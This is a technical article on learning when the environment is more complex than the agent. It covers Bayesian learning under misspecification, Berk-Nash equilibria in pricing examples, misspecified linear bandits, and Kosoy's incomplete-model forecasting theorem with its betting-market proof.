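# Reinforcement learning with incomplete models: learning when the environment is more complex than the agent

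## What does it mean for an environment to be more complex than the agent?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn from reward to act well in an environment it does not initially know. Most guarantees in the field assume that one of the models the agent can consider is correct. This assumption is usually harmless for a program learning a board game, but an agent that is a small part of the environment it is learning about cannot satisfy it. Researchers in learning theory, decision theory and game theory study what such an agent can still achieve.

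### The interaction loop and regret

Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, describes an agent and an environment interacting in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, which may depend on everything it has perceived so far, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Rewards can be scarce. In chess, for example, the agent can receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other move. The *environment* is whatever turns the agent's past actions and observations into its next observation and reward, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is a rule that uses the agent's history to determine its next action, or a probability for each action. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history.

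The *horizon* is the number of future steps over which an action's consequences matter to the agent. It may be a fixed lifetime or come from discounting, where a reward n steps away counts γⁿ as much as one now. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is roughly 100 steps. Long horizons make learning slow because a single fair trial of a policy takes many steps.

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* explains regret with the example of a bird facing several levers, each of which releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird does not know. Suppose there are two levers, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and the bird plays 1,000 rounds. A bird that knew the probabilities would expect 800 seeds. A bird that alternates between the levers expects 650, so its *regret*, the amount by which its reward falls short of a stated benchmark, is 150. Another bird tries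 each lever 50 times and then stays with the one that released seeds more often. It loses 15 seeds in expectation during the trial (50 rounds at a loss of 0.3 each), and the slight chance of settling on the wrong lever adds less than one more.

Over 10,000 rounds, the alternating bird's regret rises to 1,500, growing in proportion to the number of rounds T. A bird that slowly lengthens its trial phase as T grows can do much better. A guarantee is useful when it shows that regret grows more slowly than T, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

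### Why the truth is missing from the agent's hypotheses

An agent's *hypothesis class* is the set of models of the environment it can consider. A Bayesian agent gives each model a prior probability, shifts probability towards the models that predict well, and acts on the weighted mixture. The learning problem is *realizable* when the true environment is in the class. Otherwise, the problem is non-realizable and the class is misspecified. For a Bayesian agent, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines realizability as the true environment having nonzero prior probability. Game theorists call the corresponding condition a grain of truth.

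*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that, under realizability, a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities as long as the agent keeps to its policy. An agent cannot guarantee realizability by including every conceivable environment in its hypothesis class, because the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory rule out learning with a class that broad.

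*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the basic reason why realizability is an unrealistic condition. A forecaster has to evaluate and combine the hypotheses in its class, so it takes more computation than any one of them. Realizability therefore requires an environment simpler than its observer. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI is the extreme case. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, with more weight on those with short programs, but AIXI itself is uncomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains a second AIXI, the first one's environment may no longer be in its class, in which case theorems that assume membership no longer apply. Weaker agents have the same problem, because an agent whose hypotheses are limited to a given complexity itself exceeds that limit.

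Self-reference also prevents a Bayesian forecaster from giving every environment positive prior weight. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy observed that nobody can tell you a prediction of what you will do, because you might listen and do the opposite. Similarly, suppose an environment computes the forecaster's probabilities for the next bit and then outputs a bit to which the forecaster gave at most 1/2. After n bits, the forecaster has given the actual sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. But if this environment had prior weight w, the forecaster's mixture would give the sequence a probability of at least w, since the environment produces it with certainty. So w is at most 2⁻ⁿ for every n and must be zero. This environment is barely more complex than the forecaster, because it only has to run the forecaster and compare two probabilities.

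Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent inside the world cannot contain a fully detailed model of it. Such a model would include a fully detailed model of the agent, as big as the agent itself, leaving no room for anything else. A world much larger than the agent also has room for other agents like it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this size difference by treating the agent as an automaton that the environment simulates, so the environment necessarily has the greater capacity. The "big world hypothesis" is the general idea that the world exceeds any agent in it.

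One commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubted that the complexity of individual hypotheses is what matters. Suppose a hidden function labels each graph with either the size of its largest clique (a set of vertices all joined to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a set with no two joined). Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either, but a learner that can choose its own graphs can identify the function with one query, because a complete graph on n vertices has label n under the clique function and label 1 under the other. Someone replied in the same thread that the example works but is contrived, since it is extremely implausible that a class people can specify and an agent can feasibly learn would contain an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right, and the example also leaves out what an agent needs in order to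 act. A learner that has identified the clique function still cannot compute the label of the next large graph, and an agent that has to act needs that label.

### Missing computation, missing truth and environments that respond to the policy

"More complex than the agent" can refer to several shortfalls in the agent that call for different remedies. For example, Hutter points out that optimal chess play is trivial in a theory that ignores computation time. If a chess program knows the rules and its opponent's strategy exactly but still loses, it lacks computation or memory.

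Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails forever, and a learner's only hypotheses are coins with a fixed bias and independent tosses. The alternating rule takes almost no computation, but it isn't among the learner's hypotheses, and a faster processor would not add it. Small agents in large worlds usually have both too little computation and no true hypothesis, since limited computation is one thing that keeps a hypothesis class small. A theorem can still address one problem without the other. Kosoy's 2017 paper addresses the lack of a true hypothesis and deliberately sets computational limits aside.

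An environment may also respond to the agent's policy itself. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of human drivers who anticipate an autonomous car's driving style and users who adapt to a recommendation system's known behaviour. In such a *policy-dependent environment*, the reward can depend on what the agent would have done in situations that never arise. On the AXRP podcast, Kosoy treated this as a special case of the true environment being missing from the agent's hypotheses, because if something in the environment predicts the agent, the agent cannot also predict it. The case still deserves its own name because, for any single policy, some ordinary environment can reproduce everything the agent sees, but that environment may give the wrong reward for a different policy.

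### The copied-bit example

A sequence of bits might come in pairs, such as 00 11 00 00 11 00, where the second bit of each pair copies the first. The first bits follow no rule that the agent can represent. They may come from a process that requires too much computation to run, or from one that no program can compute. The agent can then predict the second bit of each pair perfectly, but it can't make useful predictions about the first.

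Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, remark that any child would pick up the pattern. They also give a practical example, a sequence of images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label. The labels follow from the images by a fairly simple rule, while the images themselves may follow no simple, or even computable, distribution. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, make the same point with film files. Telling black-and-white films from colour ones should be easy to learn, but it is unclear what a realistic distribution over films means.

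Solomonoff induction, the predictor on which AIXI is based, is the natural test of whether a Bayesian mixture can learn the copies. It mixes all computable hypotheses, but if no program can compute the free bits, the truth may lie outside even this class. Lattimore and colleagues found that whether it learns the copies depends on normalisation, which rarely matters elsewhere. Some programs stop producing output, so the raw probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than one. Solomonoff's normalised version divides each by their sum and becomes certain of the copies in the limit, as it does for any computable pattern of this sort, but the raw version can fail to do so.

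Their positive proof relies on a result that they cite as a private communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version of it. The bounds in the newer paper imply the convergence by a different route and also show how fast it happens. When a program of k bits computes the whole sequence, the predictor's errors over all time sum to at most about 0.69k plus a constant. When the program fixes only a pattern within the sequence, Bauwens and Kuznetsov can bound the sum of the squared errors, but their bound is exponential in k. For some patterns, the sum of the unsquared errors grows without limit, though very slowly. They do not know whether a polynomial bound holds in general, but they prove one for classification rules that run within a fixed time limit.

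The unpredictable half of a sequence may make the predictable half slower to learn, even with unlimited computation. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, so it can't serve as a model of an agent smaller than its environment.

### Incomplete models

A finite agent can state the copying rule without specifying anything else. A single pair has four possible outcomes (00, 01, 10 and 11), and a complete model gives each of them a probability. The copying rule gives 01 and 10 probability zero and leaves the split between 00 and 11 open, so it allows every distribution of the form (p, 0, 0, 1−p). The set of all distributions over the four outcomes can be drawn as a tetrahedron with one outcome at each corner, and the distributions the rule allows form the edge that joins 00 to 11.

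This edge is an *incomplete model*, a convex set of probability distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members). The model assigns no probabilities to the values of p, and economists call this *Knightian* uncertainty. A Bayesian would average over p and might arrive at 1/2, which is a definite claim about the free bits. Someone who knew how those bits arise could win money from an agent that bet on that claim.

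The constraints can be looser than copying. In one of Kosoy's examples, an observation can take three values, each with probability at least 0.1. This constraint holds for any process seen through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random value 30% of the time. Several incomplete models can be true of the same environment, each describing a different regularity. Kosoy's main theorem concerns a forecaster that learns every true model on its list.

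The research question came out of game theory. *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage agents*, an early post by Kosoy, began with Hutter's open problem about several interacting AIXI agents. Kosoy broadened it, arguing that an agent should have guarantees in environments at least as complex as itself, such as one containing an equally powerful opponent. An agent cannot simulate such an opponent without falling into an infinite loop, but it may notice certain facts about the opponent's behaviour, and an incomplete model can express them. For choosing actions, Kosoy proposed Savage's rule of minimising worst-case regret. Kosoy rejected maximising worst-case reward because, with levers of unknown quality, no policy can guarantee more than the minimum, however much reward a lever has given so far. Kosoy hoped for regret guarantees but did not prove them in the post. By 2017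 Kosoy had a theorem for forecasting, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2018), highlighted predictions about environments at least as complex as the agent. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of action that Kosoy then developed with Alex Appel, returned to maximising worst-case reward, but with a prior over many incomplete models instead of a single one.

### Four responses, and a standard for judging them

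Incomplete models are one way to handle a true environment that lies outside the agent's hypothesis class. Another is to keep the Bayesian approach and enlarge the class until it contains other learners, which means dealing with the self-reference problem directly. A learner can also assume nothing about the environment and try to do about as well, on any sequence, as the best of a given set of predictors or strategies. Kosoy cautions that such guarantees usually cover only short-term forecasts, for lack of data, whereas a Bayesian agent that has learned a true model can rely on it arbitrarily far ahead. Finally, an agent may adjust its behaviour directly, without a model of the whole environment, using whatever small memory it has.

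A policy is *sound* if there is a proved lower bound on its reward relative to a stated benchmark. The choice of benchmark matters as much as the bound. Suppose an agent guesses 100 bits of the copied sequence and earns one point for each correct guess. If it repeats the previous bit at every copy and tosses a fair coin at every free bit, its expected score is 75, provided the free bits do not depend on its future tosses. Somebody who knew the whole sequence would score 100, so the agent's regret against that benchmark is 25, and it doubles whenever the sequence doubles in length. But no policy can guarantee an expected score above 75, since the free bits might themselves be fair coin tosses. If the benchmark is the best expected score that can be guaranteed, the agent's regret is zero. An agent that gets six copies wrong before it discovers the copying rule falls six points short of this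 second benchmark, whether the sequence has 100 bits or a million.

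## What goes wrong when every hypothesis a Bayesian learner has is false?

A Bayesian learner keeps one guarantee, about its *log loss*, even when all its hypotheses are false. A forecaster's log loss on an outcome is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to that outcome. The loss is 0 for p = 1, about 0.69 for p = 1/2 and about 4.6 for p = 1/100. Because the probabilities of successive outcomes multiply, the forecaster's cumulative loss on a sequence is −ln of the probability it gave to the whole sequence.

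Let wᵢ be the prior weight of hypothesis i, and let Pᵢ(x) be the probability this hypothesis gives to the observed sequence x. The learner's mixture M is a sum of terms, none of them negative, so:

M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … ≥ wᵢPᵢ(x)

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln Pᵢ(x) + ln(1/wᵢ)

The mixture's cumulative loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is that hypothesis's prior weight, on every sequence and at every length. With a thousand equally weighted hypotheses, the excess never passes 6.9. The derivation assumes nothing about the true environment, so the bound holds even when every hypothesis is false. By contrast, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy, 2021) proves that Bayesian prediction minimises expected error when the environment is drawn from the learner's own prior, which a learner cannot assume if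 all its hypotheses are false.

The bound compares the learner only with its own hypotheses, which may all be bad. Solomonoff's raw mixture also satisfies the bound but can still fail to learn the copied bits.

### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

Suppose a learner believes that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.25 or 0.75, and gives the two hypotheses equal weight. The coin is fair, so both hypotheses are false. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by 3 and each tail multiplies them by 1/3, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there are. After 100 tosses, this difference has a standard deviation of 10. If there are 10 more heads than tails, the learner's odds in favour of 0.75 are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1.

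Before the first toss, the learner's forecast is correct, since the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5. Learning makes the forecast worse. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the learner would pay almost 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and is worth only 50 cents.

More data does not help. The excess of heads over tails is a random walk that returns to zero infinitely often, so the learner keeps switching which hypothesis it favours. But the walk's typical distance from zero grows like the square root of the number of tosses, so almost all the time the learner is nearly certain of one false hypothesis or the other. After 10,000 tosses, the chance that the odds between them are 9 to 1 or closer is only about 2.4%.

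The log-loss bound still holds, so the mixture's total loss is never more than ln 2 above that of the better of the two hypotheses. But over 1,000 tosses, its loss is on average about 130 higher than that of a forecaster who always predicts 1/2.

### Where beliefs concentrate

The usual measure of how badly a hypothesis Q fits a true distribution P is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the expected extra log loss per observation from forecasting with Q instead of P:

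D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

For the fair coin, both hypotheses have a divergence of 0.144. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, if observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior eventually concentrates on the hypothesis or hypotheses with the smallest divergence among those the prior allows. It also gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any distribution over this set. The fair coin shows how that can happen, because the two hypotheses tie exactly. If the coin landed heads 51% of the time, the hypothesis 0.75 would fit slightly better and the learner would become permanently certain of it, although 0.75 is far from 0.51. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the concentration result to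 much richer hypothesis classes and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

If the data do not come from a fixed distribution, there may be no fixed best fit. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a coin that lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. A learner that assumes independent tosses and treats all biases as equally likely at the start ends each run giving a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome it has just seen. That outcome then does not appear in the next run, which is longer than all the earlier runs combined.

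Berk's theorem also doesn't determine which hypotheses the posterior favors when several fit equally well. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, settles this for a learner with a continuum of parameters, some of which make identical predictions. In Jin's main example, a worker explains a disappointing career by her ability q and her circumstances c, each between 0 and 1. Her model fits the data perfectly if q = 0, whatever c is, and at one other point, where positive ability and bad circumstances exactly cancel. The posterior concentrates on zero ability rather than on that other point.

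The reason is that the line q = 0 has more credible parameters around it than the isolated point does. After n observations, a parameter remains credible if its divergence is at most about 1/n. Such parameters fill a strip around the line whose width shrinks like 1/√n, and a patch around the point whose area shrinks like 1/n. The ratio of the strip's area to the patch's therefore grows like √n. Jin assumes a smooth prior that is positive everywhere, and under that assumption the result holds however strongly the prior favors the isolated point.

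### When actions select the data

In all these cases, the data don't depend on what the learner does. But an agent's actions affect what it observes, so which of its false hypotheses fits best can depend on its policy.

In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) consider a seller who can charge 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The seller believes that average sales at price x are a − bx, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both true averages has a = 42 and b = 4, each outside the range the seller allows.

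If the seller always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This correctly predicts sales of 34 at price 2, but it also predicts sales of 10 at price 10, for a revenue of 100, so the seller raises the price. If the seller always charges 10, the best fits correctly predict sales of 2 at that price, but they also predict revenue of 53.6 to 60 at price 2, so the seller lowers the price again. Neither price can last, because the data from each lead the seller to expect more revenue at the other.

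Esponda and Pouzo's solution concept allows for mixing. A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* is a policy, possibly a random one, together with a belief that meets two conditions. Every action the policy takes must be optimal under the belief, and the belief may give probability only to hypotheses θ that minimise

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) D(Q(·|x) ‖ Q_θ(·|x)).

Here σ(x) is how often the policy takes action x, Q(·|x) is the true distribution of outcomes after x, and Q_θ(·|x) is the distribution according to θ. When there are several players, each must meet both conditions.

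The seller's only equilibrium is to charge 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. At these frequencies, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 10/3, which predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price, so the seller is willing to alternate between them. True revenue also averages 66.7 per round. The seller would earn 1.33 more per round by always charging 2, so regret against the best fixed price grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

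Under mild conditions, every game has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo also prove that if the behaviour of optimising players settles down in a version of the game with small random disturbances to payoffs, it settles on such an equilibrium, but they do not prove that it will settle down.

### Cycles and convergence

Nyarko had already shown, in *Learning in Mis-specified Models and the Possibility of Cycles* (1991), that a seller with a wrong demand model can keep changing prices forever. Esponda and Pouzo treat his seller as a special case of theirs. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto found a pattern in such cycles by tracking the share of past rounds in which the agent took each action. They proved that beliefs eventually track the hypotheses that best fit these shares, whether or not the shares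 converge. In the pricing example, the high price looks better when the share of low prices is above 35/36, and the low price looks better when it is below. By their theorem, a seller who always charges the price that currently looks best will keep switching, but the share of rounds at the high price, 10, will approach 1/36.

The shares don't always settle either. In another of their examples, an agent has three actions that lead to different outcomes, but it believes that its actions don't affect the outcome. Data from the first action make the second look best, data from the second favour the third, and data from the third favour the first. The shares then cycle forever, and each cycle takes longer than the last because shifting an average over the whole past takes more and more new rounds. Cycles of this kind need a space of hypotheses with at least two dimensions. When a single number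 between 0 and 1 describes each hypothesis and each mix of actions has a unique best fit, beliefs converge, provided there are finitely many equilibrium hypotheses.

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study an agent that uses Thompson sampling, a common method that draws one hypothesis from the posterior each round and acts as if it were true. For two hypotheses that recommend different actions, they classify everything that can happen. The deciding question is which hypothesis fits better under each action. A seller with two demand models illustrates the cases (the numbers here are chosen to fit their formula):

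| | Average sales at price 4 | Average sales at price 6 |
|---|---|---|
| High-demand model, 12 − p (recommends 6) | 8 | 6 |
| Low-demand model, 8 − p (recommends 4) | 4 | 2 |
| True demand, market A: 15 − 2p | 7 | 3 |
| True demand, market B: 7.5 − 0.5p | 5.5 | 4.5 |

In market A, sales at price 6 are closer to the low-demand model's prediction, and sales at price 4 are closer to the high-demand model's. But the best price is 4 under the low-demand model and 6 under the high-demand model, so acting on either model produces evidence against it. Dai and colleagues call this regime self-defeating and prove that the posterior fluctuates forever, with a stable long-run distribution. Here the seller charges each price half the time. Revenue is 28 at price 4 and 18 at price 6, so the seller earns on average 5 less per round than if it always charged 4.

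Market B is self-confirming, because charging either price produces evidence for the model under which that price is best. The seller eventually settles on one price, and early luck partly determines which. Revenue is 27 at price 6 and 22 at price 4, so a seller who settles on 4 earns 5 less per round forever. In a third regime, one model fits better under both actions and the posterior converges to it. Even then, acting on the better-fitting model may mean choosing the worse action.

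Other recent results concern where beliefs end up when they converge. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* credits Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) with showing that any action a misspecified agent settles on must belong to a uniform Berk-Nash equilibrium, a stricter kind of Berk-Nash equilibrium. Jin adds that the action must be a best reply to a belief in the explanations with the most room around them, as in the case of the worker. Sometimes no such action exists, and the agent cycles. This can happen even when the hypothesis class contains the truth, but only for a set of true parameters with prior probability zero. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) studies a model in which society misjudges one fundamental while learning about another. Beliefs in this model still converge almost surely to those of locally stable Berk-Nash equilibria, and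 each of these equilibria is reached with positive probability.

### Accurate forecasts and bad choices

The cycling in market A depends on the seller having only two hypotheses. Dai and colleagues note that the same kind of error about the slope leads to a stable equilibrium when the seller considers a continuum of intercepts and maximises expected revenue. Suppose the seller in market A considers every demand curve of the form ω − p. The equilibrium price is 5, with ω = 10. The model predicts sales of 5 at that price, and true sales average 15 − 10 = 5, so its forecast of average sales is right in every round. But the best price is 3.75, which would bring in an average of 28.1 per round instead of 25.

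Charging 4 for a while would expose the mistake, because sales would average 7 where the model predicts 6. But the seller is certain that the slope is 1, so they expect to learn nothing from the experiment. The log-loss bound does not help either, because it applies to whatever history the agent's actions produce, and in this history the seller's forecasts are as good as the true model's.

A true hypothesis in the class does not fully remove this problem. The divergence that defines a Berk-Nash equilibrium weights each action by how often the agent takes it. Actions the agent never takes therefore have no weight, and Esponda and Pouzo point out that the agent can hold any belief the class allows about their consequences. If the class contains the truth, the result is a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which the agent's beliefs are right about the actions it takes but may be wrong about the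 others. Broader experimentation can correct such beliefs, but when every hypothesis is false, it may only change which one fits best.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that a Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only that beliefs fit the data as well as the model allows, so the agent can go on holding beliefs that its own data contradict. For example, when the seller mixes between prices of 2 and 10, the model predicts average sales of 33.3 and 6.7, while the true averages are 34 and 2. A statistician who plotted the sales at price 10 would quickly reject the model. But Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so a misfit they all share leaves the posterior unchanged.

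### The cost of a slightly wrong model

These sellers' models are badly wrong somewhere. Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang (2020), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that an agent with a linear model, one of the most common kinds, can lose much more than ε per round even when the model can predict every action's reward to within ε. In a linear model, each action comes with a list of d numbers, its *features*, and the predicted reward is a weighted sum of them. The agent knows the features and has to learn the weights.

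The difficulty arises because a d-dimensional space has room for far more than d directions that are almost at right angles to each other. With d = 10,000, there are a million feature vectors of length 1 such that the inner product of any two lies between −0.075 and 0.075. Suppose each vector represents an action, and one action gives a reward of 0.13 while the rest give zero. A linear model whose weights are 0.13 times the rewarding action's features predicts 0.13 for that action and less than 0.01 in absolute value for every other, so its error is always below 0.01. But an agent that tries any other action sees a reward of zero and learns almost nothing about which action is the rewarding one. On average, it has to try about half a million actions to find it. If it stops searching without finding it, it loses 0.13 per round, 13 times the bound on the model's error.

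Sequential problems easily produce sets of options this large, since H successive choices between left and right lead to 2ᴴ endpoints. Du and his co-authors proved that when the features' error is around √(H/d) or larger, the number of episodes an agent needs may grow exponentially with H.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*, showed that the damage has a limit. By trying a small, well-chosen set of actions, an agent can always find one whose reward is within about ε√d of the best. They also gave an algorithm for k actions and n rounds with regret of order

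√(dn log k) + εn√d log n.

The first term is the ordinary loss from learning, and it grows more slowly than n. The second is the loss from the model's error, and it grows at least in proportion to n, so the guarantee stops being useful in the long run. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the second term exceeds the first after about 1/ε² rounds. For ε = 0.01 that is 10,000 rounds, so an agent with a shorter task has little reason to worry about the error.

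Long horizons make matters worse. For sequential problems in which the agent can query a simulator, the same authors bound the loss by an amount of order ε√d/(1−γ)², where ε is now the error in predicted long-run reward. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000, while an agent that earns at most 1 per step can collect a discounted total of at most 100. With 100 features, the bound is therefore informative only if ε is below roughly 0.001.

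Later work mostly studies when an agent can avoid the factor √d. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile, Mohri and Zimmert, 2020) achieves the same ε√d loss per round without needing ε as an input, but the factor √d remains. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) shows that if only a few of the d weights are nonzero, an agent can get within about ε of the best action after a number of trials polynomial in d. Dai and colleagues also cite Fan and Glynn's (2024) result that bandit algorithms optimised for a correct model are fragile under slight misspecification.

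Where a model's errors lie can matter more than how large they are. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2023) allows a linear model to be very wrong about bad actions, as long as its error on each action is at most proportional to the gap between that action's expected reward and the best one. A standard algorithm designed for correct linear models then again has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The model of the seller who settles on a price of 5 violates this condition, because it is exactly right at 5 but wrong at 3.75, the best price.

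## Can a predictor learn one regularity of a process it cannot model as a whole?

A seller who believes in a complete demand curve must predict demand at every price, including prices where the curve is wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by using models that predict only some features of a process. Kosoy proved in 2017 that a single forecaster can learn every such model that is true of its environment, however the rest of the environment behaves. In this theorem, the forecaster observes a sequence and makes predictions about it but takes no actions.

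### Incomplete models of whole sequences

Without actions, an environment is just a probability distribution μ over infinite sequences of observations. An *incomplete model* M is a convex set of such distributions, and the environment satisfies M when μ is in M. Kosoy's examples include the following:

- Copied bits: observations are 0 or 1, and M contains every distribution under which the second bit of each pair always equals the first.
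- Odd symbols: observations are 0, 1, 2 or 3, and M contains every distribution under which the next symbol is always odd.
- A noisy sensor: observations are 0, 1 or 2, and M contains every distribution that gives each symbol a probability of at least 0.1 after every history.

The copying rule determines half the observations and does not restrict the rest. The odd-symbol rule restricts every observation without determining any. Every distribution in the sensor model gives every finite sequence a positive probability, so no finite sequence can refute the model, and only long-run frequencies can count against it.

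Convexity means that if two processes satisfy a model, so does a process that picks one of them at random at the start and then follows it. The sensor model is convex because its condition, μ(hx) ≥ 0.1 μ(h) for every history h and next symbol x, is linear in μ. Suppose instead that a model contained only two distributions, one for independent tosses of a coin with bias 0.25 and one for independent tosses of a coin with bias 0.75. Kosoy's theorem would guarantee only that the forecast for the next toss ends up between 0.25 and 0.75. The forecaster can learn which coin is in use only if its list includes each coin as a separate model.

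### Kosoy's convergence theorem

After each history, the forecaster gives a probability distribution Fₙ over all future observations. The models also change as observations arrive. When there are finitely many possible observations, the updated model Mₙ consists of the distributions in M conditioned on the history, together with their limits.

Let H be a countable list of incomplete models. Kosoy's theorem states that there is a forecaster such that, for every M in H and every environment μ in M, with probability 1,

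distance(Fₙ, Mₙ) → 0 as n → ∞.

The forecaster does not need to be told which models are true. If the environment satisfies several, the forecasts approach all of them. This holds even if the environment is uncomputable or reacts to the forecasts. For example, an environment could set each free bit to a value the forecaster gave a probability of at most 1/2, and then copy that bit. The forecaster will never predict the free bits well, but its probability for a correct copy still converges to 1.

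The distance in the theorem is the *Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric*. It is the largest difference two distributions can have in the expected value of a quantity that is bounded and takes similar values on similar sequences. Kosoy has to rescale it as the history grows. All forecasts consistent with the history contain the same past, so on a fixed scale any two of them would eventually count as close, however bad they were.

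The choice of scale determines how far ahead the forecasts need to be reliable. On the scale Kosoy uses for the copied bits, each step into the future counts half as much as the one before. The forecaster's probability that a pair will match then converges to 1 for a pair any fixed number of steps ahead. This is weaker than what a Bayesian learner with a true model gets. Even when Kosoy's forecaster gives each of the next thousand pairs a 99.9% chance of matching, it may give a probability near zero to the event that every future pair matches.

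### The proof as a betting market

Kosoy adapted the proof from *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, which studies how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Their algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy and limited losses can make unlimited profits. Kosoy moved this construction from logical statements to sequences of observations, which may be random.

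In Kosoy's version, every ticket whose payoff depends on the sequence costs its expected payoff under the forecast. A gambler is a rule that chooses which tickets to buy, given the history and the forecasts.

The forecaster has to find prices at which a gambler cannot profit. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) solves this for a single bit. The forecaster names a probability p that the bit will be 1. The gambler then buys S(p) tickets at a price of p each, or sells tickets if S(p) is negative. Each ticket pays 1 if the bit is 1. The forecaster knows the function S before naming p, and S is continuous. If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster names that p and no tickets change hands. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster names 1, and the tickets cost as much as they could pay. If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster names 0. Because S is continuous, one of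 these cases must hold, so the gambler's capital never grows.

The argument fails if the gambler's purchases don't vary continuously with the price. Suppose a gambler buys one ticket at any price up to 1/2 and sells one at any higher price. If the environment always outputs the bit the forecaster thought less likely, and 1 in a tie, this gambler makes at least 50 cents every round. But if the gambler's purchases fall smoothly from 1 to −1 as the price rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the forecaster can set the price at 0.5 and lose nothing.

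For richer observations, a fixed-point theorem replaces this case analysis. It shows that for any continuous bet, even one that depends on the forecast, some forecast puts all its probability on the outcomes where the bet pays most. The price then equals the highest possible payoff, so the gambler cannot profit. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Takemura with a version of this result from 2004 and derives it from an earlier lemma by Levin.

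A list of models requires many gamblers, which Kosoy combines into one by capping each gambler's losses, giving the gamblers decreasing weights and pooling their bets. The forecaster then sets prices at which the pool cannot profit. Suppose the other gamblers can cost the pool at most 3 dollars in total, and one gambler's bets enter the pool with weight 1/100. The pool would profit if this gambler won more than 300 dollars, so the gambler can never win more than that. By the same reasoning, a hypothesis's prior weight in a Bayesian mixture limits how much better its cumulative score can be than the mixture's.

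The last ingredient is a bet that is profitable on average whenever the forecast is inconsistent with a true model. If the forecast lies outside a closed convex set M, a hyperplane separates them. This hyperplane corresponds to a ticket that is worth more under every distribution in M than under the forecast, so buying it is profitable on average if any of those distributions is the true one. For the copied bits, the ticket pays a dollar if the next copy is correct. If the forecast gives a correct copy a probability of 0.9, the ticket costs 90 cents and always pays a dollar. For the noisy sensor, a forecast of (0.05, 0.6, 0.35) prices a ticket on the symbol 0 at 5 cents, but the ticket is worth at least 10 cents if the model is true. For the nonconvex pair of coins, if the forecast is 0.5, no ticket on the next toss alone is profitable on average under both coins.

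Kosoy assigns a gambler to each model and each tolerance ε. The gambler bets only when the forecast differs from the model by more than ε, and its expected profit is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. Because bets on distant events take a long time to settle, it places new bets only when little uncertainty remains about the old ones. If the model is true, the gambler's losses are limited with probability 1, and it would win without limit if its stakes added up to infinity. The forecaster's prices rule out unlimited winnings, so the total stakes must be finite. The forecast's distance from the model therefore eventually falls to ε or just above it. This holds for every ε, so the forecast converges to the model.

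Earlier methods could already handle some of these models. In the *sleeping experts* setting of online learning, each expert makes predictions in some rounds and abstains in others. Kosoy notes that the copied bits fit this setting if only the next observation matters. The odd-symbol model does not fit, because it makes a partial prediction in every round.

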